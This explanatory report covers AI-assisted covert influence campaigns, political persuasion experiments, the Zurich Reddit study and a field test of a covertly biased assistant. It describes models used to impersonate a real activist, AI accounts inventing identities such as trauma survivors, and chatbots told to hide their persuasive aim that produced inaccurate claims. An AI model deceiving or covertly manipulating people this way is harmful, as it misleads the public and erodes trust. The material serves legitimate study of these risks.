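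That is about one ninetieth of the number of articles on the French agency's sites, but it earned a rating two categories higher because editors had accepted the articles and published them for their own readers. It is unclear how many people read them. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but not all followers read every article. Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions.

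The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a supposed research centre in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its public head, "Mia Clark", was a persona. The operators hired people in the region to do research, and OpenAI believes these employees didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been the employees' original work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

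There were exceptions that matter for the rating. The operation used ChatGPT to help produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, some of which circulated online. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. In Ecuador, a fact-checking outlet had already examined a false video about citizens being recruited to fight for Ukraine. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that the operatives impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

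Johnson connects the high rating with these fact-checks and official denials. They are good evidence that the claims had spread, because governments rarely deny rumours that nobody has heard, but poor evidence that people believed them. A denial also exposes more people to the rumour, along with the statement that it is false. Much of the material that drew a response was sound or video, so although a model may have written the script, the public never saw it as text.

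The highest-rated operations in the two companies' reports, Dark Clark and the radio operation in Bangui, were also alike in having real local staff and in relying on a model for office work as well as propaganda. Anthropic found that the operator in Bangui used Claude to score employees' articles, recommend whom to dismiss and write employment contracts that demanded political loyalty. A count of published AI text would not include any of this office work.

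Ratings have gone up since OpenAI's early reports. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise is weak evidence that better models have made propaganda more successful. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

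### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

Takedown reports describe operations that already use AI, so they can't show what the same operators would have achieved without it. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, makes that comparison for DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that looked like an American news outlet. The site had mostly copied articles from other outlets with little change. In September 2023, it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them.

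After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, 880 American adults judged articles from both periods. The later articles were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones, so the operators had increased their output without an obvious loss of quality.

Comparing one site with its own past can't fully separate the model's effect from other changes. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, within weeks of the switch, and would have given any site that covers world politics new subjects. The operators may also have had more money or staff. The increase in output is easier to attribute to the model, since a person takes much longer to rewrite an article than a program does.

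The study measured how much the site produced and how people reacted when researchers asked them to read its articles, but not how many people visited the site by choice. If a site doubles its output but its visits stay the same, each article has on average half as many readers, and the total effect is unchanged. Extra articles can make a site look like a working newsroom, which may make a planted falsehood more credible, but this also depends on someone leading readers to the site.

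### Why takedowns can't give a prevalence

Takedown reports can't establish prevalence because they count articles without the total needed to calculate a share. The 8,913 articles on the French agency's sites are one network's output. Nobody knows how many political articles appeared in those 20 languages over the same months, or how many of them were covert propaganda, so the network's share of either is unknown. The number of exposed operations also doesn't show how many exist.

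The count also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic reported one influence network in its first threat report and nine operations in September 2026. Some of that increase may be real, but Anthropic had also built new automated detection from what it learned in each case. Companies also exchange tips, so finding one operation leads to finding others in the same region or run by the same people. Without OpenAI's tip, Anthropic might have missed the Kenyan operation and counted eight. A fall in the number of reports could mean fewer operations or smaller investigation teams.

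Operators can also work entirely out of a developer's sight by running an open-weight model on their own machines. In February, OpenAI described an effort it had learned of only because a participant with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the participant called "cyber special operations". According to the reports, the effort had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

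The same user had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. It refused, but later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. Bans and refusals by one company can therefore reduce the number of operations it sees without reducing the number that exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also described a growing number of operators who appeared to combine models from different developers, in which case each company sees only part of the work.

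Finally, the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so its nine operations can't be used to estimate how often a typical operation succeeds. Commercial interests may also affect the choice. Both campaigns in OpenAI's June report attacked American AI or technology policy, and accounts connected with one of them accused OpenAI of losing its users' data. The evidence may be sound, but a company has more reason to publicise propaganda against itself than a successful campaign that its own monitoring missed for a year.

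### Does AI bring an audience?

Most people who study these cases agree that AI makes covert campaigns cheaper, but they disagree about whether cheaper production leads to more influence. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* lists drafting, translation, changes of tone, replies and branding among the tasks that now cost less, but notes that an operation still needs people, infrastructure and a political aim.

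On a sceptical reading, producing more text rarely brings a campaign a larger audience. Nearly 9,000 articles on fake news sites attracted little attention. Posts from one batch did well or badly depending on who published them. The operations that reached the public used a radio station, state media, editors who accepted a pitch, and local employees. We would expect this from Simon and Altay's argument about attention.

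An older campaign also supports this reading. In July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, the *Daily Beast* exposed at least 19 invented commentators who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces on Middle Eastern politics in 46 publications. The Iranian operation of 2025 and 2026 placed a similar number of articles in about a quarter as many outlets, over a somewhat longer period. ChatGPT may have let fewer people do the work, or let people with weaker English do it, but the Iranian operation was no larger than the earlier one.

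Critics of this reading reply that companies mostly catch clumsy operators, and the reports contain evidence for this. Iranian propagandists named their own institutions to Claude, and the French agency ran its 70 supposedly independent sites from a single deployment, which let Anthropic connect them. If skilled operators are also better at finding audiences, the exposed cases make covert AI text look less effective than it is.

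A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose there are 100 influence operations, 80 careless and 20 careful. None of the careless ones reach the mainstream media, but ten of the careful ones do, so the true success rate is 10%. If companies catch half the careless operations and a tenth of the careful ones, they expose 42, of which about one succeeded. The apparent success rate is then 2.4%, about a quarter of the true rate.

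The bias could also run the other way, because successful operations attract more attention. Suppose that every operation that reaches the mainstream media gets caught, while the others get caught as often as before. The companies then expose 40 careless operations, the ten successful ones, and one other careful operation. Ten of those 51 reached the mainstream media, which is nearly 20%, twice the true rate. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger for real operations.

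Sceptics argue that an operator can hide the model but has to show the public the posts, so journalists, fact-checkers and platforms would have a chance to notice a covert campaign with millions of real readers, whichever model wrote the text. Dark Clark partly supports this. Fact-checkers and governments responded to its false claims in the spring of 2026, months before OpenAI described the operation in October. But they were reacting to particular falsehoods, and a false claim can be widely known while the operator behind it remains hidden. A network of invented citizens who only express opinions gives fact-checkers nothing to refute, so its posts could spread further before anyone investigated.

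Of the nine operations Anthropic reported, it banned several before they could build an audience, so their low engagement doesn't show what they would have achieved in a year. Security Affairs adds that a network with a website, a brand and apparent experts can stay quiet until an election or a crisis gives it an opening. This is possible but hard to test, because an operation waiting for an opening looks the same as one that has failed. The French network and the Burke Institute had each been online for months without gaining much of an audience for its text.

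AI text may help operators get past the people who control access to an audience. Before language models, awkward phrasing often exposed foreign propagandists. The operators promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian, and the Iranian operators used it to polish articles for editors. An editor who would have rejected a badly written pitch might accept a fluent one. This is the most plausible way AI could increase reach, and the *Daily Beast* case shows only that operators could manage without AI. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many pitches editors rejected before and after operators began using models, and takedown reports don't include rejections.

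Networks in which AI agents run the accounts could also change the economics, because they would automate replies and relationships as well as writing. People mostly controlled the topics, accounts and publication in the operations covered by these reports, but the Iranian opposition network had already gone further. It told Claude to imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts as a model for his style, and to hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They already trusted the activist and had no reason to suspect a stranger.

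Better data on reach would require developers and platforms to combine what they know. A developer could give a platform all the text that a banned account had generated, and the platform could count the real people who saw every post. Jessica Brandt, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI companies should report on threats as routinely as social media companies do. Regular reports would make the cases easier to compare over time, especially if companies also published how many accounts they had investigated. These reports would still leave out operators who run their own models, whose text only the platforms could find.

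## How persuasive AI text is in controlled experiments

Takedown reports can show where covert AI text went, but they contain almost no evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind, which controlled experiments measure directly. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), leads many of the largest political experiments. This makes the results easier to compare, but much of the evidence therefore depends on one group's methods.

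### How the experiments work

Researchers typically pay a few thousand people recruited online to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to read a persuasive message written by a model and others, the control group, to read something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. Afterward, everyone rates the policy again. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their later ratings that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the message.

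The effect is the difference between the groups' averages. If readers of the message end at 56 and the control group at 52, the message moved opinion by 4 points. If answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, that is 0.16 SD, which can be compared with results from studies that used other scales. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 1.1 points. Asking for opinions beforehand greatly reduces this error, because most of the variation between people was there already. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, the typical error falls to about 0.5 points, and an effect of 2 points becomes easy to detect.

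Researchers also use "points" for a change in the share of people who agree with a statement. If a message moves everyone in a group from 48 to 52 on the scale, the average rises by 4 points, but the share above the midpoint rises from 0% to 100%. Opinions in real groups are more spread out, but the share can still change by many more points than the average. A 20-point change in the share in one paper may therefore not reflect more persuasion than a 12-point change in the average in another.

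People often confuse whether AI text persuades more than no text with whether it persuades more than human text. Which question matters depends on what the AI text replaces. If a columnist has a model draft a piece she would otherwise have written, the model changes public opinion only by the difference between the effects of the two drafts. But probably nobody would have paid people to write most of the French agency's nearly 9,000 articles, so whatever effect they had on their few readers counts in full as an effect of AI text.

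### Single messages

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of AI text against real propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release. They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main claim, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles on the topic. Each of 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the six topics and, as a control, answered questions on the other four without reading anything. Agreement with an article's main claim was 24.4% among people who had read nothing on the topic, 47.4% among those who had read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who had read GPT-3's version.

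These effects are very large for political persuasion, mainly because the claims were obscure. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US–Mexico border. Few participants can have had a firm view on this, and the question largely repeated what they had just read. The experiment shows that people will often believe an article about an unfamiliar subject, and that GPT-3 could already exploit this nearly as well as professional propagandists.

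Goldstein and colleagues also tested how much more persuasive the AI articles became with a little human help. When a person removed the two articles (of 18) that had missed the point, agreement rose to 45.6%. Using better prompts and picking the best article on each topic raised it to 52.7%, higher than agreement for the real propaganda. The 52.7% figure overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers chose the best articles after seeing the results. Some of those articles will have scored well by luck, and a propagandist has to choose before publishing.

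AI text was also about as persuasive as older propaganda in the comparison of DCWeekly's articles. *Generative propaganda* compared only articles about the war in Ukraine, so that a change of subject could not explain the result.

Opinions on familiar policies move much less. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. GPT-3 and its successor wrote messages of about 200 words. Ordinary people wrote rival messages in the first two experiments, with a $100 prize for the most persuasive in the first. The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 101-point scale and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. The human messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. AI text was clearly more persuasive than no text, and the researchers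 could not distinguish its effect from that of text by amateurs. They did not compare it with text by political consultants.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including Goldstein's and Bai's, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 SD, with a margin of error from 0.05 SD in favour of people to 0.09 SD in favour of AI. On the scale used above, that range is from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of AI.

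That near-tie is an average of 12 comparisons with differing results. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of the variation was more than chance, so AI probably beat people in some settings and lost in others. When they analyzed model, topic and format together to explain the variation, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But they acknowledge that an analysis with five explanatory factors and only 12 results can fit almost anything. They stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and the newest model they included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the near-tie covers only models up to early 2025.

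*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but that the gains shrank as models grew. The study used 720 messages on ten policy issues, written by 24 models, and surveyed 25,982 Americans in the spring of 2024. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. In the main analysis, each doubling of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training) added about 0.9 points, so going from one billion to two billion helped as much as going from 150 billion to 300 billion. A curve that fitted the data better was even flatter at the top, and implied that a model with 30 trillion parameters would gain only about 1.25 points over one with 300 billion.

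The smallest models did badly because they wrote incoherently or strayed from the subject. The advantage of larger models shrank when the team adjusted for whether messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued the assigned side, and the largest models already had perfect scores on these measures. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers. In a preprint of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), the team cautioned that they had not trained any model to persuade, so a model trained for persuasion might do better.

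For covert campaigns, the small difference in persuasiveness between models matters more than the average effect. A model with seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, wrote messages about as persuasive as those of Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models at the time. An operator banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore switch to a free model and lose little persuasive power, at least for posts and short articles.

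Tailoring messages to the reader has increased their persuasive effect less than many people feared. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 participants' personal details during the experiment, but its tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring, or from letting people interact with the model. Larger experiments have since found that interaction does increase persuasion.

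### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. A typical chat lasted nine minutes, although participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay. Some people instead read a 200-word message by one of the same models. Conversations moved opinion more than messages did, by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. This implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. Seven points is not much more than the 5.8 from 2024, so single messages do not seem to have become dramatically more persuasive, though the country and the issues were different.

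The team then studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own views before arguing, were less persuasive than models given no strategy. Across 91,000 conversations, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

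The evidence that the claims themselves caused the persuasion is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a conversation in other ways. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable chatbot, could matter even more than instructions. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models. It raised one that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two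 versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart, whereas the team estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add only 1.6 points. Personal targeting, tried in three forms, added 0.4 points.

Gains in persuasiveness came with losses in accuracy. Overall, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods probably weren't what convinced people, because telling a model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to produce 25 claims in one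 chat runs out of good ones.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Their first experiment reused Hackenburg's instruction on using facts word for word. The instruction slightly helped three of the four models in that experiment but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, measured as the share of people who took the chatbot's side. These mixed results don't yet support a general rule about how facts affect persuasion.

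The researchers also compared the chatbots with a real campaign video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and the video by 13.5. Earlier work on older models had found no such gap. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a chatbot typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns and could answer objections. The comparison is a fair test of what a campaign might get from each format, but it can't show that the AI argued better than the person in the video.

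### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in format by having human and AI persuaders use the same chat window. A website randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI persuader and didn't tell them which. Three experiments on British policy issues used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average shift in opinion on a 0–100 scale, compared with a non-political chat.

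| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion contest | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
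| AI models | An instruction to supply facts | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI average. After a coaching tool showed the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, they made more claims per chat, but their improvement in persuasiveness was within the margin of error.

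The AI's lead over the coached debaters came from the volume of text it produced. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the team limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero.

An operator who wants a chatbot to pass for a person has to slow it down, since participants rated the slowed AI as more human-like than the fast one. A chatbot posing as a citizen would therefore probably lose the speed advantage that let the AI beat the debaters. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, and the operator could run thousands of them at once.

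Participants were also poor judges of the AI's honesty. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt the AI had lied or made things up. But the experiment had no fact-checkers or opponents to point out the errors, as public debates often do.

### From opinions to actions

Because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up, the same team added an experiment with money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

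*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured political acts as well as donations. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of pigs. After chatting for about seven minutes, they could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

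Earlier experiments had mostly measured opinions, on the assumption that whatever changes minds best will also move people to act best. The first experiment tested this by comparing 15 combinations of model and instruction type, and the second by comparing eight persuasion strategies. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most signatures. The correlations between opinion change and signatures were 0.05 and 0.18.

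The correlation of 0.18 is very imprecise because it is based on only eight strategies, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The results on the use of facts are more informative. How much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

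The researchers also found that opinions moved mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Political campaigns have long tried to get supporters to act, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind. An undisclosed AI campaign could do the same, getting real people to sign petitions or write to legislators without any change in opinion polls.

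### How far the results apply to undisclosed text

Most of these experiments gave participants no clear notice that a particular text or partner was AI, but participants' suspicions varied. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, 94.4% of the people who read AI messages about assault weapons thought a human had written them. Newspaper readers today are in a similar position, except that hardly anyone had reason to suspect a chatbot in late 2022. The consent form for Hackenburg's 2025 conversations said that participants might talk to an AI. In the comparison with experts, nobody told participants what they were talking to or asked them to guess, but an instant reply of 294 words is a strong hint that it came from an AI. The models in the petition experiments had instructions to hide their persuasive purpose, as a covert operator's models would.

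All of these studies also paid participants for their attention. In the comparison with experts, participants earned about £12 an hour and chats on policy lasted 14 minutes, so each conversation cost the researchers nearly £3 in participant pay. Campaigns usually can't do this. Suppose a campaign's post appears in 100,000 feeds, 5,000 people read its argument properly, and 100 accept an invitation to chat. If the post moves its readers by 6 points on average and the chat moves its users by 13, the total shift is 30,000 points from the post and 1,300 from the chat. The real numbers of readers and chat users could be very different, and measuring them takes field experiments such as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

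The effects faded over time, but some persisted. In Hackenburg's 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Among participants in the comparison with experts who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had donated more after a chat with the AI were no more generous than others when they received another £1 about four and a half months later.

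The remaining 1.9 points are also some evidence against the old objection that participants give the answers they think researchers want. Few people would keep that up for six months to please a researcher, and fewer would give a campaign group their name and email address for that reason.

### How serious the danger is

One reason for alarm is that AI text need not be better than human text to matter. If a free model writes as persuasively as a person, anyone can produce persuasive text in any quantity, including groups that could never afford to hire writers. Goldstein and colleagues point out that their experiment measured the effect of one article, whereas a propagandist can show a reader many, each in a different style, so that they seem to come from independent writers. In the conversation experiments, AI was more persuasive than the best human persuaders the researchers could find.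 A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single chat would be a large effect for a campaign in a close race, if it could get enough voters to chat.

There are good reasons to discount these numbers. Each participant heard one side, with no rival campaign, sceptical friend or hostile comment to answer it. The experiments also covered issues on which opinions could still change, whereas election campaigns tend to be fought over subjects on which people have already made up their minds. In the experiment with 24 models, the messages barely shifted opinion on affirmative action but shifted it much more on veterans' healthcare. Participants were people who sign up for paid surveys, and the actions they took required only a signature or a few pence. The paper comparing AI with experts argues that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence, because it varies much more.

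Experimental results should be discounted more for published text than for conversation. A column or post written by a model is about as persuasive as one written by a person, and most of the extra ones will go unread. AI did better than people in private conversation, where an operator needs to reach only a few well-chosen targets. The exiled Iranian opposition network had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with the activist's own contacts. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers, and they note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Someone who used AI to impersonate a friend would combine the target's trust in that friend with the AI's persuasiveness, which none of these experiments tested.

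## Covert AI persuasion tested outside the survey

Outside survey experiments, people aren't paid to read undisclosed AI text and can ignore it. Two teams have tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to these. One worked on a Reddit forum and reported a very large effect, while the other worked inside a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks and reported a very small one.

### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

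r/ChangeMyView is a forum with almost four million members on the discussion site Reddit. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the author awards a "delta" to any reply that leads them to reconsider or modify their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to these posts.

The team, which has stayed anonymous, described its method in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A program removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For the generic replies, the models saw only the post. For the personalised ones, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned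 deltas. For every post, the program generated 16 candidate replies, had a model choose the best in a knockout tournament, and usually posted the winner after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

In some of the replies, the AI invented a life story. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity in the first person, such as a job, a nationality or a past trauma, and 75% cited an outside source such as a law or a research report. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments made no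 claim to authority of any kind.

The generic replies earned a delta 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18%, and those from the retrained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human replies. The team calculated that the personalised AI did better than 99% of regular human commenters.

The team assigned posts at random to three kinds of AI reply, so it could compare them fairly. Guessing personal details made no clear difference, which fits the weak results for tailoring in survey experiments. Replies from the retrained model did about half as well as generic ones, a gap only slightly larger than chance would often produce. But the team did not randomly assign any posts to human writers, so the headline comparison with people is much less secure.

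### Why the comparison with people is weak

A delta shows that a poster publicly acknowledged some change of view, however small. In the draft's example, someone who wants higher pay for teachers in shortage subjects awards a delta to a commenter who proposes higher pay for all teachers. The poster has amended the proposal but hardly abandoned it. Nobody asked posters to rate their views before and after, or checked a month later whether the change had lasted. People who post on this forum have also invited others to change their minds, so they are unusually receptive. The experiment measured nothing about people who read the thread without posting, who matter more in most public debates.

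The 3% figure for humans covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones. The AI replies were typically 226 words long, and each was chosen over 15 others. A fairer test would have randomly assigned some posts to people with time to write a careful answer. The comparison with regular commenters partly addresses this problem, and the team also found that replying quickly did not explain the AI's success. But regular commenters still chose which posts to answer, while the AI was assigned its posts.

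Deleted posts are a more serious problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped the 583 that were later deleted and based its rates on the remaining 478. People who leave their posts up may be more engaged and therefore more likely to award deltas. The draft describes no such exclusion for the human replies. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That count probably includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts, so the rate isn't a better estimate, but it suggests that the AI's lead depends heavily on which comments are counted.

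Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, add that some of the original posters may have been bots, in which case the AI was persuading other AIs. This is possible, since Pangram later found that about one in nine Reddit posts that start a discussion were AI text, although people may have submitted many of them. But bots would also have awarded deltas to human commenters, so bots could explain the AI's lead only if they preferred AI replies.

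The AI replies probably did earn more deltas than the average human reply, since it would take a great deal of bias to erase a gap this large. But the draft can't show that AI argues three to six times better than people. The invented identities make the comparison harder still, because a reader may have been swayed by a supposed survivor's experience and not by the argument. Felix Simon, one of the two sceptics behind *Don't Panic (Yet)*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, 2026). The Reddit experiment mixed the two and can't separate their effects.

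### The dispute over consent

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the forum bans undisclosed AI text and that the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked.

The researchers admitted breaking the rules and apologised, but argued that they had no alternative. They said people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study based on consent can't show what a malicious operator could achieve. They also pointed out that users of this forum ask for arguments against their own views.

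The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did not follow it. Alpert and Adams say the committee reviewed a plan for arguments based on values, and that the team never sought approval for tailoring replies to individuals. The instructions for the model that profiled users also included the false claim that those users had given informed consent.

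Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford whom Ho interviewed, accepts that deception can be justified when research has high social value, but sees informed consent as the basis of respect for the people studied. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thinks the harm goes beyond individuals, because the forum depends on its members trusting that they are arguing with people.

The researchers had a better argument for hiding the topic and timing of the persuasion than for hiding the whole study. Participants in the later chatbot experiment were warned that they might encounter persuasive information but not told what it would be about, and the experiment still tested covert persuasion. Such a warning is harder to give on a public forum, but the team could have asked the moderators, who regularly cooperate with researchers, and a likely refusal was a poor reason not to.

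The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. According to Swissinfo, it later stressed that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal demands on 28 April. Within two days the university confirmed that the team would not publish, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also permanently stopped using the data. The 18% figure therefore remains in a draft that outsiders can't check, and the questions about deleted posts and the human comparison will probably stay unanswered.

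### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The chatbot experiment is a much stronger test of cause and effect, because a control group used the same chatbot without the hidden persuasion. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built an assistant with the usual commercial features, such as web search and voice conversation. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and recruited 3,160 participants, who used the assistant normally for about four weeks.

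From 5 August 2026, when the assistant talked to 1,422 of these people, it had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 people used the unmodified assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of them to have a single conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, much like the chatbots in survey experiments. About four in five people in each group took the survey, which asked them to rate three statements about basic income.

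| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month for all adults | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
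| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

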